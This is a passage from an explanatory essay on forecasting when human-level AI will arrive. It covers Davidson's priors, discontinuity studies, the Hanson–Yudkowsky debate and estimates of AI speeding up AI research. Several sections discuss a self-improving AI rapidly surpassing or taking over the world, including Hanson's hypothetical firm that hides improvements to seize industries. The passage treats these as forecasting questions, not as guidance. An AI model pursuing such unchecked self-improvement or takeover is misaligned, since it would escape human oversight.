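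A rough number can also be more useful than a word. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells an exchange between the physicists Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 percent, which Rabi did not consider remote. Fermi had no record of past chain reactions to count, but Rabi could tell from his estimate that the possibility was worth taking seriously.

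The odds also depend on how many breakthroughs remain. If human-level AI requires rolling a single 1, the chance of success within ten rolls is 40%. The chance falls to 9% if it requires two 1s and to 1% if it requires three. Yudkowsky expects that after the next breakthrough we still won't know how many more we need. Two people could therefore agree about how often breakthroughs happen, while one puts the chance of success at 40% and the other at 1%.

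### Estimating the odds from past failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tries to estimate the odds of AGI without knowing how likely any one attempt is to succeed. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe about its arrival if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort went into the research each year and that AGI hadn't arrived.

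He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events about which we know almost nothing. The rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the real attempts, so after n real failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

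Davidson thinks this is far too high. The same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. He therefore replaces the 50% with a much smaller number, f, the chance of success in the first year. If f is 1/300, for example, it is as if there had already been one success in 300 attempts. The rest follows in four steps:

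1. After n real failures, there has been one success in 1/f + n attempts. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(1/f + n).
2. The chance of failure next year is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n).
3. The chance of failing for m years in a row is the product of m fractions like this one. Each fraction's denominator is the next one's numerator, so almost everything cancels, leaving (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + m − 1).
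4. The chance of at least one success in those m years is 1 minus that, which simplifies to **m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)**.

AGI did not arrive in the 65 years from 1956 to 2020, and the forecast covers the 16 years from 2021 to 2036. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 65 + 16), or 4.2%. With f = 1/100, it is 16/(99 + 65 + 16), or 8.9%.

### Choosing the first-year chance

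Davidson chose f by looking at four reference classes. He considered all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | What it suggests about f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
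| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, he listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he also gave a more cautious figure of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. If f were high for all the technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020, we should expect several transformative inventions every decade, which is more than we see.

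He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He added that someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The choice of f matters more than anything else in the formula. Lowering f from 1/50 to 1/3000 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 0.5%. If f is 1/300, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises that chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because f contributes 299 to the denominator, while all the years of failure contribute only 65.

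This weakens the common skeptical argument that decades of failure show human-level AI is far off. With f at 1/300, 65 years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/365. The drop is small because someone who starts with such a low estimate already expects early failures. Davidson concludes that anyone whose estimate for 2036 was much below 5% must have reached it mainly by believing, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

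He also tried counting effort instead of years. AI research was attracting more people and using far more computation, so a year in the 2020s might count as more attempts than a year in the 1960s. His central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% when he counted researchers' working years and 15% when he counted computation. He then combined the three methods, starting with a weight of 30% on each and the other 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

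One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's method, called the method useless because a "first trial" of building AGI has no clear meaning and no sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this by setting the first-trial probability, f, from a more natural judgement, such as the chance of success in the first century, so nobody needs an opinion about the year 1956. The forecast is then almost the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But someone still has to make that judgement, and the formula provides no way to check it.

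### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Davidson's best data came from mathematics. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved, so a proof is a good example of a breakthrough nobody can schedule. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, noted when mathematicians had posed and settled each one, and updated the list in 2020. Her statistical method also accounts for conjectures that are still open.

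The share of conjectures still open halved every 117 years, so a quarter were still open after 234. This means that a conjecture's chance of being solved in the next year is the same however long it has been open, as with the die. That chance is about 0.6%, or 1/170, which is where Davidson's figure comes from. The chance of a solution within ten years is about 6%.

These are conjectures that people remember, and they may not be typical. Some may be well known because they are hard, and old ones may be easier to remember if somebody solved them. Davidson also doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

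The rate may also have changed since 2020. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances made by an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

Like the story about Rutherford, a list of solved problems leaves out the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI was good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and that its successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". AI has had more impressive successes since then, but estimating a new half-life would require knowing how many problems AI had attempted. Until that number is known, 117 years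 is best read as the half-life for mathematicians working without today's AI.

### When progress counts as failure

A more serious limitation of Davidson's formula is that the only research result it takes into account is whether AGI exists yet. A year in which researchers learn nothing counts as one failure, and so does a year in which AI goes from failing school exams to passing them.

If we apply the formula again at the end of 2025, with f still at 1/300, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next year has fallen from 1/365 to 1/370. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 11/(299 + 70 + 11), or 2.9%, down from 4.2%. Anyone who relied on the formula alone would have come to think AGI slightly less likely during the five years in which AI systems became able to write software and hold conversations.

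Davidson knew about this problem and said his forecast was only a starting point, which people should adjust using other evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term odds too high, because the best AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Today the same omission probably makes them too low.

He also tested models in which AGI takes several steps in sequence. Their odds were lower in the early decades but eventually came within a factor of two of the simple formula's, because the models left open how many steps researchers had already completed. In the die example, this means putting some weight on needing one more 1, some on needing two, and so on. Evidence that AI has completed some of the steps would justify moving weight towards the smaller numbers, and proponents and skeptics disagree about that evidence.

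### How often technology jumps

A breakthrough might also make AI improve so suddenly that forecasts based on earlier trends become useless. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often this has happened in other technologies. It looks for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, including bridge lengths, lamp brightness and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

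The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a machine's output was growing by two units a year when it reached 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump came 95 years early. They recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

They found 88 jumps, in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but many came from trends too irregular to tell what would have happened otherwise. Only 14 were both large and a clear break from the previous trend, and ten events produced all 14. Nuclear weapons were one of these events, and brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

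About a third of the trends therefore had at least one large, clear jump. That is much higher than the rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They started with about ninety suggested cases, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count posted on LessWrong, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes, for comparison, that only a third of those were large and clear in AI Impacts' sense, which would make the share 8%.

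Many of the trends also cover centuries. On average, each had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, which implies roughly a 1% chance in any given decade. Anyone who expects a jump in AI by 2036 therefore needs a specific reason, such as a new insight or AI improving itself.

But a technology can have a breakthrough without a jump of this kind, so the study is less reassuring for skeptics than it looks. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, although computers overtook the world champion during that time. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, didn't produce one in image recognition either, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

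The criterion also makes jumps hard to find in fast-moving fields. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 129 days. At that rate, ten years of progress is 28 doublings, or a more than 200-million-fold increase. If a new idea raised the horizon from 12 hours to a working month overnight, that would equal only 16 months of progress, and AI Impacts would not have recorded it.

### Splitting the forecast in two

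None of these records can show whether AI needs another breakthrough. A forecaster who is unsure can make one forecast assuming current methods are enough and another assuming a new idea is necessary, then weight each by how likely its assumption is. Davidson combined his methods in much the same way.

Two invented forecasters, Nora and Sam, are estimating the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036. Both put the chance at 80% if current methods are enough. If a new idea is necessary, both put it at 15%, because someone has to find the idea and then build a system that uses it. They disagree only about whether current methods are enough. Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that they are, and Sam thinks 20%.

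- Nora's forecast is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 15%, or 60.5%.
- Sam's forecast is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, or 28%.

Nora expects human-level AI by 2036 and Sam doesn't. They already agree on how fast companies can build data centres and how long new ideas usually take, so they would learn little by arguing about either. They should look for evidence about whether current methods can do what they haven't yet done, and they would need to agree in advance on what counts as a current method.

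Now suppose Sam still gives current methods only a 20% chance of being enough, but decides that if they aren't, there is a 50% chance that someone will find the missing idea and use it to build human-level AI by 2036, because so many researchers are looking. His forecast rises to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%, or 56%, almost as high as Nora's. The case in which a new idea is necessary contributes 40 of those 56 percentage points.

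## Self-improving AI: a debate in which each side rejected the other's method

If AI systems help researchers look for missing ideas, and each system helps build a better successor, decades of research might take only a few years. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which later became a book.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought machines would probably match human intelligence this century, though neither claimed to know the decade. Both also expected an economy full of such machines to grow far faster than today's. They disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself within weeks or even hours until it far surpassed everything around it. Hanson expected AI companies, their suppliers and their customers to speed up together, because they would buy and copy one another's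 improvements.

Their argument also bears on when human-level AI will arrive. If AI that is still well below human level can speed up the remaining research, the date moves closer.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from the history of the world economy, which he divided into three periods of roughly steady growth. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. The first transition made growth about 250 times faster, and the second about 67 times faster. If a third transition sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

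This outside view relies on very few cases and doesn't explain what would cause the next transition. To ask whether one small team could cause it, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson pointed out that toolmakers have always used tools to make better tools. These bursts of mutual improvement usually die out, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

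Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If any small team should have got far ahead of the rest of the world, it was this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

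Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two earlier occasions when something did take over the world, by which he meant events like the rise of the human brain, not farming or industry. He and Hanson were therefore using different reference classes. If self-improving AI is like farming and industry, it should spread through the economy, but if it is like the human brain, one kind of mind could far surpass the others. Nobody can tell from history which class it belongs to.

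Hanson also listed factors that help one competitor get ahead of the rest, such as how well it keeps secrets and how little it depends on suppliers. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He said this was one of the factors he paid most attention to. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it.

### Yudkowsky's chain reactions

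Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and in the post that followed it, gave five reasons why progress might jump:

- In a *cascade*, one development leads to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing.
- In a *cycle*, the same kind of step repeats, and the output of each round feeds the next.
- An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did.
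- *Recursion* is improvement of the thing that does the improving.
- *Magic* is his name for what a less capable mind can't foresee. Victorians could imagine flying machines, but few of them could have imagined nanotechnology.

His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built in Chicago from layers of graphite and uranium. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers in place and the control rod far enough out, k was 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes, so anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

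Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was loose. Neutrons can split one uranium atom after another in the same way, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time. Still, he thought that one could ask, at a high enough level of abstraction, what the AI's average k was.

He then discussed three things that had failed to take off. The first was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. By his simplified arithmetic, a compiler that made itself 20% faster and used the extra speed to find more improvements would then be 24% faster than the original, then 24.8%, and would never get past 25%.

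The second was Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could change its own rules of thumb, including its rules for changing rules, and it became champion at a war game. But its improvements led to too few further ones, and it stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight. Lenat concluded that it knew too little about the world, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a database by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation reasonable. They all knew that Eurisko had stalled, but that alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

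The third was Engelbart's mouse. Yudkowsky suggested that a computer made people perhaps 10% better at various kinds of problem, while people still did most of the work of improving computers. The outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that computers had made office workers only 10% more productive, even at building better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind's own design should count as recursive. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the gains that people could reinvest in making better tools. They were close to disagreeing about the size of those gains, which neither had measured.

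### "Black-box engineers and scientists"

Yudkowsky objected to using economics for this question at all. He argued that economists study repeated production because they can observe it many times, and that they treat productivity gains as coming mostly from outside the system, from "black-box engineers and scientists". If so, a growth curve that human brains produced is a poor guide to what happens when the brains themselves improve. He invited economists to correct him if this was a parody of their field.

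Hanson and another commenter pointed Yudkowsky to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that treats new ideas as a product of the economy. Hanson particularly recommended Martin Weitzman's work on how new ideas come from combining old ones. Yudkowsky wrote that he retracted his words and was reading the papers.

He retracted the claim that economists ignore discovery, but a narrower objection still applies. A growth model can relate the number of researchers to the number of new ideas without describing how anyone has an idea, so it may be wrong about researchers who think in a new way. One reader argued that such models would need much more detail about mechanisms before they could be applied to minds that learn faster than ours. Hanson granted that the models were far less precise than nuclear physics, but he thought evidence constrained them at least as well as it constrained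 Yudkowsky's theories.

Hanson objected to untested abstractions. New concepts such as "recursivity" are easy to invent, and they tend to fit the past because their inventor already knows what happened. In a post titled "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that people should test an abstraction on familiar cases before applying it to a remote one like self-improving AI. This is good advice, but it can't settle the dispute by itself. Yudkowsky's whole argument was that the innovators themselves would change, and a concept that works well for ordinary innovation might fail once they do.

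A reader the others call Tyrrell wrote that the exchange hadn't got past the "talking past each other" phase. In Tyrrell's view, Hanson had never denied that a cycle can cause a sudden change, as the reactor shows, and Yudkowsky needed to show where Hanson's argument overlooked this. Tyrrell added that Hanson might just as well be the Fermi of the story, since he had a model and a definite prediction (Tyrrell understood him to give Yudkowsky's scenario less than a 10% chance). Yudkowsky would then be like a bystander warning that something unexpected might happen at layer 32.

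Other readers thought the analogy with Fermi flattered Hanson, because Fermi had a precise mechanism that he could check as he went and Hanson had only a rough trend drawn from a few historical events. Tyrrell agreed that the analogy was poor, but objected that Yudkowsky answered a specific argument with general lessons about how to think. He said that this wasn't a conversation, though he allowed that it might be the only way to settle such questions.

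Tyrrell was right about the reactor, but Hanson's use of Engelbart has a similar weakness. Neither one reactor nor one project that fizzled shows whether self-improving AI would improve explosively or stall.

### Who predicted better

Nobody has yet seen what happens when AI takes over AI research completely, so the main disagreement remains untested. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also made smaller predictions. In 2023 a reader scored the ones in the 700-page book and gave Hanson a slight edge, though other readers of the same passages favored Yudkowsky.

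Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which Hanson thought was promising. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge of the real world, and today's leading AI systems don't rely on it. He also thought AI would probably arrive before brain emulation, whereas Hanson leaned slightly the other way.

Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a roughly human-level mind. Nobody has refuted this guess, because it concerns the best possible program. But someone who relied on it would not have expected AI progress after 2012 to depend so heavily on bigger computers.

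Hanson was also right that AI designs would converge, as car designs did, and that improvements would spread. Yudkowsky expected designs to differ so much that an improvement to one AI would be of little use to another. Most leading systems now use versions of the same design, a neural network called the transformer, so a better transformer can help with speech, images and text.

Whether other predictions came true depends on how one reads them. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI could do without much of the knowledge that people have accumulated. He cited as support AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go in 2017 without studying any human games. But companies train language models on a large share of everything people have written. One commenter compared such predictions to astrology, because people still argue about whether they came true after the outcome is supposedly known.

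Hanson's successes support his view that improvements spread between companies. They are weaker evidence about how strong the feedback will be, because an intelligence explosion could also happen across a whole industry.

The essay *Foom & Doom 1* still defends a sudden and local takeoff. It argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and cites the human brain as proof that it exists. Someone who found this core could build a far more powerful AI that needs much less computing power. On this view, big computers have been important since 2012 because current methods need them, and the next method might not. This reply is coherent, but it makes the forecast depend on a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict.

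### The question they shared

Suppose that each unit of improvement in AI leads to r further units, because better AI helps with the research. The first unit leads to r more, those lead to r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = **1/(1 − r)**.

| r | Total from one initial unit |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

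The first row describes Yudkowsky's compiler, whose gain never exceeds 25%. The table also shows why people with similar views of AI research can expect very different futures. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 adds less than one unit to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

The formula leaves out time. If r is exactly 1 and every round takes a year, AI improves by one unit a year without limit, but that growth is too steady to be called an explosion. The formula also treats r as fixed. In Yudkowsky's account, an insight could raise r suddenly, while a skeptic expects r to fall as researchers use up the easy ideas.

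A company can also have a different r from the economy around it. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to 1.2 more units across the whole economy, but three-quarters of those depend on other companies' chips, data and discoveries. A company that cut itself off would have an r of only 0.3. In this example, Hanson would be right that no UberTool can take over the world alone, but growth in the whole economy would still explode.

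### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence and attacks only the growth that is supposed to follow. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect human-level AI next year. The philosopher considers sustained, accelerating growth so implausible that it needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

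- *Good ideas become harder to find.* Research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it was less than one.
- *One slow step can hold up the rest.* If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster.
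- *Growth runs into physical limits.* Chips need energy and very expensive factories, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- *Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.* Exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

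He also argues against simply extrapolating past growth. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad replies in detail to two defenders of the explosion. One of them, Chalmers, had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, can't show that the pattern lasts. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

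The philosopher Nick Bostrom had modelled an AI that becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, so that its intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. He based this partly on Moore's law, assuming that chips had kept improving under roughly constant research effort. Thorstad points out that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going grew about 18-fold from 1971 to 2014.

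This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but the same figures don't show that a feedback loop would die out. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of output. If the chips had been doing the research, so that effort grew in step with output, those returns would have been more than enough to make growth accelerate.

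Thorstad could correctly reply that a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. But then the argument depends on how much more research a better AI can do, which is an empirical question that the claim "ideas become harder to find" doesn't answer.

His point about slow steps is also a stronger argument against an explosion than against human-level AI arriving soon. If research could speed up at most tenfold, infinite growth would be impossible, but 30 years of progress could still happen in three.

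### An estimate of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses growth theory to estimate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is. The paper avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean such different things by it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists explain that some people use it for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Two people can therefore agree about what is happening in the laboratories and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

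The economists ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration". AI progress has this property if it would keep speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their simplest estimate, the answer depends on three quantities:

1. *How much algorithms improve when research effort grows.* Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a 1% increase in effort goes with an increase of about 1% in efficiency.
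2. *How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.* This includes the work that AI does. It is the quantity they know least about.
3. *How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The product of the three factors is r. If the first is 1 and the third is 6.5 index points per unit of logarithmic growth, r reaches 1 when an extra index point raises research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

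To estimate the actual figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. That makes r about 0.6, so the loop isn't self-sustaining. But by the formula above, an r of 0.6 would turn each unit of outside progress into about 2.5 units.

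Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below even the 9% average.

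The economists call their calculation very rough and think the real figure is rising. The METR note concludes that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Their method also revives the old argument about black boxes. They say nobody understands the returns to intelligence well, but that they only need to measure how much research speeds up when AI improves. Yudkowsky could object that a figure measured while AI assists people may not hold once AI works alone. Hanson could answer that people can at least test this concept on nearby cases, since each new model provides another measurement.

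### What AI contributes to AI research now

Some evidence suggests that AI's help with AI research is growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares AI's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That shows OpenAI values the agents, but the starting share was probably tiny.

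The recent speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's models is more direct evidence, but a one-time increase in speed can't show whether r is above 1. A loop with r at 0.5 would also speed up progress before settling at a new, faster pace. Researchers could distinguish the two cases only later, by whether progress kept accelerating. Naam found that AI is improving more slowly at real work inside OpenAI than on benchmarks, which is a reason to expect less from the loop.

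The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows what AI can do when most of the easy improvements are gone. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models made only small contributions.

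Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. The robot may help a lot at first and then run out of apples it can reach, even if it never tires. A better robot can reach higher, so the question is whether the robots improve faster than the remaining apples get harder to reach.

The loop may also improve the wrong abilities for human-level AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI optimize algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work requires. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, especially where a computer can check the results. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. A skeptic who thinks AI can't form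 new concepts can therefore accept that it will soon write most of the code in AI laboratories. But a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a better way to learn, which would then help with everything else, so this isn't a reason to be confident that human-level AI will arrive late.

Forecasters, too, often predict different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI would exist that could build its own successor without help. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave chances of 20% and 8% that, by 2029, a measure combining computing power and better algorithms would be growing three times as fast. Either event could happen without the other, so these forecasts don't necessarily conflict. In 2024 about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went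 to experiments and other training whose results it never released directly. An AI that could design all of those experiments would still have to wait for computers to run them.

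## Who has to prove what

Growth models and lists of past breakthroughs are consistent with a wide range of dates for human-level AI, so each side tends to argue that the other has to prove its case. Proponents treat continued progress as the default. Chalmers expected human-level AI "absent defeaters", which leaves critics to find a defeater, and Demski at first asked why progress should happen to stop near human level. Skeptics treat the present state of the world as the default. They argue that most predicted revolutions never happen, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence.

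Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. Forecasters can give a probability such as 30% instead, so for them the burden of proof is a starting probability and the amount of evidence needed to change it.

### Nielsen's reasonable person

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. He divided Vinge's sequence into three events:

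- **A:** people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- **B:** those computers quickly make themselves far more intelligent than people.
- **C:** the world changes beyond recognition, which is the singularity.

C requires B, and B requires A, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B),

where P(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen gave each factor a range instead of a value. He thought that anyone who put A at 1% or 99% would be claiming to understand brains and computers better than anybody does. People are also routinely overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

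| | Lowest reasonable value | Highest reasonable value |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 10% | 90% |
| P(B\|A) | 10% | 90% |
| P(C\|B) | 20% | 90% |
| Product of the three | 0.2% | 73% |
| Product if each step becomes two, with the same bounds | 0.0004% | 53% |

Nielsen was struck that even the most extreme skeptic he could call reasonable had to give the singularity a 0.2% chance. He thought a moderate person would say between 1% and 50%. He concluded that anyone who dismissed the idea as nonsense needed a deep insight into why it wouldn't happen.

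The last row of the table shows a problem that an anonymous reader raised in the comments. The reader added a step between B and C, in which the superintelligent machines take an interest in the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. If each half of the old step has a probability of 20% to 90%, the range for C given B becomes 4% to 81%. Splitting all three steps this way makes the lowest reasonable probability 500 times smaller, without any new evidence about AI.

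Nielsen replied that his equation is true by the definition of probability, and that adding a step changes nothing because the two new factors must multiply to the old one. He is right, but the reader was objecting to his bounds. If the two new factors must multiply to at least 20%, they can't both be as low as 20%. If they are equal, each must be at least 45%. So Nielsen's bounds can't hold for every possible step, and the equation is no reason to think they hold for his three.

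Nielsen's later defence was better. He said people should multiply the probabilities of the steps back together and ask whether they believe the result. When the reader proposed a longer chain, Nielsen pointed out that one stretch of it implied a 99% chance that people would design a working AI and then never get it running. That is a good reason to reject the reader's numbers, but it relies on judging the combined step directly, and someone who can do that doesn't need the chain.

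Only A matters for the arrival of human-level AI. Nielsen's range for A, 10% to 90% within a century, is a judgement about how little anyone knows, and the multiplication provides no further evidence for it.

### Long chains and long lists

Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives his example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages, with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning, but Trump's chance in prediction markets was 75%. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so Silver should have given the last two stages higher probabilities from the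 start.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and get 0.4%. They admit that any such method is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend their estimate by saying that they judged each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. In a world with AGI, for example, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect a higher risk of war. This avoids the mistake Yudkowsky attributes to Silver, provided they actually imagined those worlds and not just the present one with AGI added.

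The event they forecast is also much harder to reach than human-level AI, because it requires AI and robots to do nearly all valuable work, at scale, for less than $25 an hour. They give a 60% chance that people will invent the necessary algorithms by 2043, so someone could accept their overall estimate of 0.4% and still think the main software problem will probably be solved by then. Their lowest factor, the 16% for running costs, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, which is at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra and Erdil used.

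Proponents can make the opposite mistake. They often say there are many routes to human-level AI and any one would be enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that small overestimates add up when the list is long. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 3% chance, the total is 30%, but someone who guesses 6% for each gets 60%.

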